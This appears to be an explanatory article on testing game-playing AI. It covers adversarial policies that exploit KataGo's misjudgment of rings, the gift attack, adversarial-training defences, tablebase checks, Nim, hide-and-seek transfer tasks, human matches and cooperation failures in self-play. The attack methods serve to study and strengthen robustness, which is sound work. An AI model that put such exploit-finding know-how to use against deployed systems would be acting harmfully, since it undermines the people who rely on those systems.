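| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each is based on only 50 games. The longest searches also ran 1,024 threads at once, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

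The team also tested KataGo on ten positions from games it had lost with short searches. In eight of them, 500,000 visits were enough for it to find a winning move. They then took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

When its opponent searches longer, the adversary partly compensates by setting deeper traps. The capture came about 6 moves after the decisive mistake against shorter searches and about 8 moves after it against longer ones. A longer search also relies on the same network, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search will give few visits to moves that would save it.

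### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

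Tseng and colleagues repeated this test on KataGo's December 2023 network. More training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to as much as 92%, but it won only 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They also found a new weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

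In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days of compute to adapt an older adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger, oblong ring.

For the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, it quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against that adversary at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But the final adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Every adversary attacked a ring, but the rings differed in size, position or the stones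 inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo had to learn to handle each variation separately.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods of points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch by self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, and an adapted version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

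| Network under attack | Attack | Attacker's training, as a share of the network's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another adapted ring attack | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
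| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New attack, from an early adversary | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | New attack, from the original adversary | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The shares include the training of any earlier adversary that an attack started from. The last row reaches 467% because of this and because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the original adversary to the transformer took about 410 additional GPU-days.

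These tests don't cover KataGo's newest networks. KataGo began using a larger network for self-play in April 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei has since adopted one of KataGo's new transformer networks. The earlier transformer lost games, so the new design may not remove the weakness, but the new networks have had much more training.

### What a failed attack shows

At 4,096 visits, the final adversary of the series won 59% of its games against the nine-round network, while the two new attacks won at most 5% of theirs. If Tseng and colleagues had tried only the two new attacks, the network would have looked nearly safe at that setting.

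The same thing happened during the series. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, which made those networks look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of those networks, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on weak versions of the attack.

It's also hard to know when to give up on an attack. The original ring adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against long searches. Another adversary, which started from KataGo's own network, made no progress in 50 million training steps before the team stopped training it.

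Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the computation needed to train a successful attacker. If the attacker has to win half its games, this can't exceed the computation needed to train the target itself, because an exact copy would win half. Any attack that takes less computation lowers this limit. The true minimum remains unknown, because someone may find an attack that takes even less.

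In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days and the defenders only 282, so finding the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but finding those attacks would take most of the compute.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

One possible cause is the network's design. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a convolutional network might learn to estimate a group's safety by passing information between neighbouring points, which could fail when the group loops back on itself. The transformer also lost, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. But Tseng and colleagues tested only one transformer, and they don't rule out that a deeper transformer or a different design would solve the problem. They also cite a network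 that mixes the two designs, which handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still got some of them wrong.

To find the error in KataGo's network, Tony Wang's team compared the network's activity on a ring position with its activity after they changed one stone to break the ring. Clear differences first appeared at layer 26, in a few channels. Extra training on rings changed the same channels. These results help locate the error but don't explain why the network learned it.

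Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only its equal may settle on a way of judging groups that works well enough against that opponent, and self-play then gives neither side an incentive to build rings. League exploiters, like those in AlphaStar, might have found the weakness during training. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method as alternatives, but they didn't test either in Go.

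Wu puts more weight on the rarity of rings in the training games. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he gives the example of eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. An eye is usually false, meaning it gives no lasting protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a ring can survive with two eyes that both look false by this rule. A network that has rarely seen rings will tend to judge them by what it learned from ordinary groups.

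These last two explanations overlap, since self-play makes rings rare, but they differ on whether more varied opponents would be enough. The nine-round experiment suggests that a little more variety isn't enough, because KataGo met many rings and still lost to the next variation. But nine similar adversaries are a small sample of the possible opponents, and a large population might do better. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can vary in so many ways that any training set is likely to miss some combination, whereas people usually grasp the idea from a few examples.

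### Average strength and worst-case strength

The attack arguably barely affects KataGo's average strength. If one opponent in 1,000 used it and won every time, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Tony Wang's team knows of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A mistake that almost never comes up may not matter to someone reviewing ordinary games.

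The reply is much weaker when opponents can choose their strategy, because anyone who knows the ring attack can use it in every game. Human players have learned to do so. The result also shows that average strength is a poor guide to worst-case performance. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Stronger players may form fewer cycles among themselves, as in the "spinning top" account, but a strong player can still lose to a weak one that specializes in exploiting it.

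Defending against the worst case can also reduce average strength. At 4,096 visits each, the original, undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the version from the nine-round experiment, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of ordinary strength when they chose how many games to play against adversaries. KataGo's official training includes far fewer attack positions to preserve its strength in normal games.

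## Checks from outside the training loop: solved positions, transfer tests and human players

An agent's rating depends on the other agents in the pool, and an attacker that fails to beat it may have missed a weakness. So researchers also use benchmarks that don't change while the agent trains: positions with a known correct result, tasks outside the game, and human players.

### Chess endgames with known results

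Chess is far too large to solve from the opening, but computers have worked out the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting both kings. They begin with all the checkmates and work backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. The finished list, called an endgame tablebase, lets a program play these positions perfectly by looking up each move.

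Tablebases grow quickly with the number of pieces. The three-piece endgame of king and queen against king has 144,508 positions, according to *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), which compares hand-built neural networks with exact answers. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that seven-piece tablebases take over a hundred terabytes.

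Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, on endgames with three and four pieces. A move counts as an error if it changes the correct result, for example from a win to a draw. They tested an intermediate and a strong version of the network, each with and without search, to separate the network's errors from those of the whole program. Search removed most but not all of the network's errors, although these are about the simplest positions in chess. Haque's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extends the test to five pieces.

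A chess tablebase can show that a particular move was wrong, which a rating cannot. But it covers only endgames, so a program could play every endgame perfectly and still lose in the opening. The measured error rate also depends on which positions the tester picks. Many tablebase positions would never arise in a sensible game, and a program may have seen nothing like them in training. *Assessing Human Error*, a study of human players, avoids this problem by taking positions from recorded games.

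A tablebase also treats all moves with the same result as equally good. In a drawn position, it rates a move that sets a trap most opponents would fall into no higher than one that gives the opponent an easy draw.

### Checking positions that no tablebase covers

Composed puzzles with a known solution can test a program on fuller boards. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a puzzle with a forced checkmate, and Leela did not find it after examining 60 million positions. About 92.5% of those positions followed a tempting capture, and only 7.4% followed the knight check that starts the mate. The network had given the capture a prior of 15.8% and the check 7.4%. The winning line also includes a sacrifice by a side that is already behind, so it looks bad until the search reaches the mate. The composer designed this puzzle to be hard, so one failure on it is weak evidence of how often Leela misses a mate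 in ordinary games.

Another method works even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value. For example, mirroring a position should not change its value, and neither should playing the only legal move, once the sign is reversed for the change of player. If two such evaluations differ by 0.4 on Leela's scale from −1 to +1, at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more.

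The study ran these checks on 400,000 positions from a database of games. It also generated 200,000 positions without pawns, which can be rotated and reflected in seven ways without changing their value. Leela already plays better than any human at 400 visits, but at that level it sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. A program can pass all these checks and still be wrong if it makes the same mistake in both versions of a position.

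### Nim, a simple game that self-play fails to learn

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Unlike chess, Nim has a simple rule for perfect play from any position. Write each heap as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones, and add up the columns. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
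|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If any total is odd, the player to move can win by making all of them even. Here the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, which leaves totals of 0, 2, 2 and 4. The other 24 legal moves all lose against perfect play.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and judged it by two standards. A "champion" wins from the starting position, so it only has to handle the positions that come up in its own games, while an "expert" finds the right move in every legal position. Their program could become a champion on very small boards but got much worse as they added heaps. They put its limit at fewer than 10 heaps, although they would have expected a method this successful in chess and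 Go to handle more than 50. On larger boards, the network's move probabilities and values were no better than random guesses, and changing the training settings made little difference.

The difficulty is parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Someone who sees only half of a chess board can often still guess who is ahead, but in Nim a single counter can reverse the result. Covering a small part of the position can make the rest useless for predicting the winner, so the network gains nothing from being nearly right. Self-play makes this worse because in early games between weak players, the player who should have lost often wins, which gives the network wrong labels. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing at parity. When the network is guessing, the search has nothing to guide it beyond the last few moves,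 so its results make poor training targets.

A neural network can represent the solution to Nim, however. One of the hand-built networks in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* computes Nim's rule without a table of stored answers and scores 100%, so the obstacle in Nim is learning the rule from self-play games. For a reduced version of Connect Four, the same approach needed 751 stored exceptions to reach 99.28%.

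AlphaZero's method need not have failed as badly in Go as in Nim, because most Go positions give the network useful partial information and Nim positions don't. But the distinction between champion and expert also applies to Go. KataGo is far better than any human in the positions that normal games produce, yet it misjudged rings, which are legal but almost never came up in its own games.

### Hide-and-seek and its transfer tests

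Many games have neither a tablebase nor a simple rule for perfect play. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI faced this problem with simulated hide-and-seek. Hiders got +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. The agents could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move.

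Over hundreds of millions of games, each side kept finding answers to the other's latest strategy:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. Hiders built shelters by moving boxes and locking them.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. Hiders locked the ramps before the seekers could move.
5. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" on them to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes as well.

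In hide-and-seek, as in other self-play training, the reward doesn't measure progress. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the hiders' reward fell, although the hiders had not become worse at hiding. Baker and colleagues thought Elo ratings would track improvement more reliably than reward, but wouldn't show whether it came from a new strategy or from refining an old one.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" tested whether training on hide-and-seek helped agents learn five separate tasks. It trained three networks on each task: one previously trained on hide-and-seek, one previously trained by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations, and one with random weights.

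| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of starting from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many boxes went left and right | Slightly worse than the network trained on unfamiliar situations |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
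| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as random weights, but slower learning |

The shelter-building result in the last row is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent much of their training building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were tied to the rest of its behaviour in the game. They think the three better results came from reusing what the network had learned to detect, while shelter building required it to reuse a whole skill in a new setting.

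An agent can't score well on these tests by exploiting a quirk of its old opponents. But the tests measure how useful the network is as a starting point for other training, not how well it plays hide-and-seek, so an excellent hider might transfer badly. The choice of tasks also matters a lot. If Baker and colleagues had chosen only the three tasks in the middle of the table, the results would have looked consistently good.

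### How matches against people differ

Human players are outside opponents who learned the game in a completely different way. How much a match against them shows depends on who plays, how many games there are and how much chance people get to look for weaknesses:

| Program | Opponents | Games | Result for the program | Chance to study it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol | 5 | 4 wins, 1 loss | Small |
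| AlphaStar, 2019 | Players on StarCraft's public ladder | 90 | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Almost none |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 3,193 public teams | 7,257 | Won 99.4% | Four days |
| DeepNash, 2022 | Ranked players on the Gravon website | 50 | 42 wins | Limited |
| Ataraxos, 2025 | Pim Niemeijer | 20 | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Three weeks |

Five games against one champion are weak statistical evidence. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won 4–1 or better about 19% of the time. AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie in 2017 made luck a much less likely explanation. Lee stood to earn $20,000 for each victory on top of a $150,000 fee, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, so he had a strong incentive to win. Fortune (2016) reported that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expected Lee's one win to help the team identify AlphaGo's weaknesses.

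AlphaStar, DeepMind's league-trained StarCraft program, beat two professionals 5–0 each in its first matches, in December 2018. DeepMind used a different agent in every game, so the players couldn't apply what they had learned about the previous one. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, won a live game in January 2019 by repeatedly threatening AlphaStar's base with a transport ship, which kept drawing its army home. But he faced a newer agent with a restricted view of the map, so AlphaStar's loss can't be attributed to his experience alone.

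In the 2019 test, AlphaStar played anonymously on the public ladder against people who had agreed to take part but didn't know which opponent was the program. The final agents played 30 games with each of the three races, and the ladder's ratings allowed AlphaStar to be compared with a very large number of players. Because AlphaStar was anonymous, people played as they normally would and couldn't prepare for it. The result therefore describes its average strength against good players meeting it for the first time.

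After OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the program online. The games used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, the characters that players control. OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 games, to 29 teams in all, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it.

If every team had been equally likely to win and had played about the same number of games, it would have been unlikely for even one team to beat OpenAI Five more than once. Some teams must have been stronger, played many more games or found a method that kept working. The 99.4% win rate doesn't show which, and it would have been the same even if one of those teams had learned to win every time. For someone looking for weaknesses, the few repeat winners are more interesting than the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won.

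### DeepNash on a public ranking

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes a test of DeepNash on Gravon, the largest Stratego website. DeepNash won 42 (84%) of the 50 ranked games it played over two weeks in April 2022. Gravon ranks only players who regularly face opponents of similar strength, so DeepNash couldn't climb by beating beginners. Its rating of 1799 put it third for the year, behind players rated 1868 and 1831.

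DeepNash played 50 games against people on an online Stratego site, so its true win rate against such opponents could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The results made it one of the best players on the site, but two people still ranked above it, and nobody had yet shown that a program could beat the very best in a long match. DeepNash also won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs, but those played only at the level of human amateurs.

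### Ataraxos against Niemeijer

Sokota and colleagues arranged such a match for Ataraxos, their self-trained Stratego program, in July 2025. Its opponent, Pim Niemeijer, had won four world championships, more than any other active player, and had spent over 600 weeks as world number one. They played 20 games over three weeks. The match had to be long because good Stratego players choose many of their moves and set-ups at random, so a competent player beats a stronger one more often than in chess. A champion also needs several games to learn how an unfamiliar opponent arranges its pieces.

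Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to his play. The three weeks gave him time to rest between games, prepare and try to exploit patterns in its play. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, so he still had money to play for in every game after he could no longer win the match. Ataraxos ran on a single H100 processor and took about 1.26 seconds per move on average, faster than people play.

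Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85%. This result is unlikely to be due to luck. If both sides had been equally likely to win each of the 16 games that had a winner, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 with a probability of 17 in 65,536, or about 0.026%. This calculation treats the games as independent. Sokota and colleagues point out that they weren't, because Niemeijer changed his play during the match, but his changes should have helped him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had advised DeepMind on DeepNash, considered the arrangement a large handicap for Ataraxos.

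DeepNash's 84% on Gravon and Ataraxos's 85% against Niemeijer are not comparable, because Niemeijer was a much stronger opponent than the average ranked player on Gravon and had three weeks to study a single program. Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up, said that margins between top players are usually very small.

One player's style might also happen to suit Ataraxos. In early August, the team therefore let people at the Stratego World Championship play against it. Ataraxos won 38 games and lost 2. These opponents were more varied but probably weaker on average, and each had little time to find a weakness.

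The match was the closest human equivalent to the trained attackers described earlier, but 20 games are a very small search for weaknesses. KataGo's trouble with rings apparently went unnoticed for years, so a champion could miss a weakness in three weeks.

### KataGo against Shin Jin-seo

By 2026, nobody expected a person to beat a top Go program on equal terms. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had lost to the Korean program HanDol when he was 18. He told Aju News that professionals of his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard. In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which gives the weaker player extra stones on the board at the start.

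The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, with a total of 96 GB of memory. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo therefore had at most about 48 minutes of thinking time in the second game, which lasted 290 moves.

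| Game | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won when Shin resigned | 245 moves |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 moves |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 moves |

Shin started the first game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, thanks to the two stones. The estimate began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead. Such estimates normally assume that both sides play about as well as the program, so they greatly overstate a person's chance of holding a lead against it.

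After this defeat, Shin changed his approach and chose the "flying dagger" for the second game, the same sharp opening that had exposed blind spots in some Go programs on CGOS. He wanted to use up space, and the opening lasted until move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. At move 160, he cut off some of KataGo's stones. This increased his lead from 6 points to 8 but lowered his estimated chance of winning from 99% to 98%, because it made the position more complicated. The estimate later dropped as low as 89% before he won.

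In the third game, Shin avoided large fights and concentrated on keeping his territory. *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), in the Korean newspaper 이데일리, describes his recovery as returning to his own style instead of imitating AI. Shin said he would like to try again under less favourable conditions.

### What the handicap measures

As with ratings, one-sided matches reveal little about how much stronger one player is than the other. Shin would lose all three games 97% of the time if his chance of winning an even game were 1%, and 99.97% of the time if it were 0.01%. No match of reasonable length could distinguish these two cases.

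A handicap makes each game more informative by bringing the two sides' chances of winning closer to even. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* says that the stones and extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. The handicap needed to even the chances is a measure of the difference in strength, and an organizer can search for it by changing the handicap between games. PRNewswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026) announced seven "handicap-adjustment" games between a Go program and different professionals in Seoul that April.

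The score of a handicap game gives another measure. The two stones put Shin about 18.5 points ahead at the start (around 17, according to 羊城晚报). He lost this whole lead in the first game. He won the second game by 4.5 points, after losing about 14 points of the lead, and the third by 11.5, after losing about 7. These figures are rough because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to make the win safer.

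Three games can't establish that two stones make the players equal. A 2–1 result is consistent with a true win rate for Shin of about 9% to 99%. A handicap game also tests a somewhat different skill, since Shin could win by simplifying the position and protecting a lead he would never have in an even game. The result applies to KataGo at 20 seconds per move on this hardware, and longer searches or faster processors would probably increase the handicap Shin needs.

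Other evidence suggests that winning with two stones was still a considerable achievement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes Lee Sedol as saying he had lost to AI even with a two-stone start. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that KataGo had won overwhelmingly against other professionals at the same handicap, and that most observers had thought even one win for Shin would be a success.

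### A handicap missing from the headlines

The organizers gave Shin a two-stone handicap because KataGo is much stronger. The headline of the 观察者网 article begins with the two stones, but others omit them. The Seoul newspaper 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) describes a "human victory" over the AI god of Go, and PC Gamer's headline is *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. A reader who sees only the last two headlines would think that the best human had overtaken the best programs, ten years after AlphaGo.

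PC Gamer is also wrong, even setting aside the handicap, to call Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, because the Go expert who learned the ring attack had beaten it years earlier. Shin's narrower claim is that he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap. The expert's wins depended on a particular weakness, whereas Shin won with ordinary good play, so his match is much better evidence of how strong KataGo is in normal games. It is not evidence that the ring weakness is gone, because he didn't test for it.

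## Games with partners or more than two sides

In nearly every test so far, one side's gain was the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium policy protects its player against any opponent, as the even mixture does in rock-paper-scissors. This protection disappears when players have to cooperate or when there are more than two sides. An agent can then play perfectly with copies of itself but fail with everyone else.

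### Many equilibria, and no way to agree on one

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which a person makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the program chooses a branch that would give it 3 points if the person replied well, but the person replies badly and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The program aims for a branch worth 8 if both choose well, but the person chooses badly and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

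Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who must each pick one of ten levers without talking. Each gets 1 point if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. Each shared choice is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. In self-play, an agent quickly settles on one lever and scores 1 with a copy of itself. But a second training run may settle on any of the ten, so agents from separate runs average 0.1 together. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because players who choose different equilibria still get the value of the game.

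Now suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9:

| Lever the agent learns to pick | Score with its own copy | Average score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine that pay 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice for strangers because it is the only one they can single out. Agents trained by self-play don't learn to choose it because copies of the same agent can coordinate on a lever with a reward of 1.

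Players who meet repeatedly can also adapt to each other. According to DiGiovanni and Zell, most algorithms with guarantees for play with both copies of themselves and strangers first propose a solution, then adapt if the other player doesn't go along with it. In one of them, CMLeS, copies recognize each other by playing a sequence of moves that simpler players wouldn't always match. Players may lose a significant number of points during this testing period, and the theory rarely puts a limit on the loss.

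### Other-Play and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes what self-play maximises. Let J be the average score of a pair of policies. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)), taken over all relabellings φ that leave the game's rules unchanged.

In the lever game, φ randomly shuffles the nine levers that pay 1. If an agent always picks the third lever, its partner is then equally likely to pick any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and score 1/9 on average. φ leaves the 0.9 lever in place, so agents that pick it always match and score 0.9.

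Other-Play was tested on the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players try to build a stack of five cards in each of five colours, for at most 25 points, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The game ends after three misplayed cards. Self-play agents turn hints into private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for which "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Other-Play training randomly relabels the colours differently for each player, so a code tied to red stops working.

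Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using different random seeds and network designs, and measured cross-play, the average score when agents from separate runs play together. SAD is a standard self-play method for Hanabi, and an extra task trains the network to predict whether each of its own cards is playable.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
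| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, even though the cross-play scores differ by nearly 20 points. Other-Play helps a great deal, but the extra task alone helps slightly more, apparently because it ties play to the actual cards. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it removes only codes that depend on them. One agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are shuffled.

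The problem also occurs without neural networks. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 runs of counterfactual regret minimization on a tiny version of Hanabi settled on different conventions, and players from runs with different conventions failed when paired with each other.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent did better 15 times, worse 3 times and equally well twice, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed. So good cross-play between agents trained by one method is only weak evidence that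 they will play well with people, who don't share the method's habits.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. They trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents. They trained a third group alongside a model that had learned to imitate people from roughly eight recorded games per kitchen.

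Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and would wait for their partner to empty it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept to one direction and repeatedly bumped into people until the people gave way. Training with the human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the inflexible agents.

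Imitating people isn't the only way to make an agent more flexible. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human games:

1. Train 32 self-play agents from different random seeds.
2. Save each at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
3. Train a new agent to do well with all 96 of these frozen partners.

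Different seeds provide different conventions, and old checkpoints provide partners with less skill. In StarCraft, old checkpoints kept an agent from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies, whereas here they teach it to help a weak partner. The table gives average deliveries per game:

| Training partners | With a model of people | With other self-play agents | With a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
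| All checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The last column is the least surprising, since the 32 untrained checkpoints also played randomly. In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups with its partners than agents trained by self-play or with a human model did, and people preferred it. The human model had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so this result doesn't show that human data is useless.

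A pool of reward-maximising partners also leaves out people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is optimal but a person may prefer tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi did better with people than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Play clearly matched one of the trained conventions in only 47% of 5,000 sampled situations, so part of the benefit may have come from practice in a wider range of situations.

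### Six players at a poker table

Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by playing copies of itself with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, then searched for better moves during each hand. Theory gave no assurance that this would work. With six players the method may not approach an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium policy can lose money if two opponents change their play at the same time. (Deviation ratings give each agent a unique rating in such games, but they don't tell a player which equilibrium the others will follow.)

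Pluribus probably succeeded because poker gives players little reason to cooperate. The rules forbid collusion, and most players usually fold early, leaving two to play out the hand. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) contrasts poker with Diplomacy, in which players have to form temporary alliances to make progress.

### Diplomacy and the wrong crowd

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order names the exact attack the other player orders. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so two allies repeatedly face something like the lever game.

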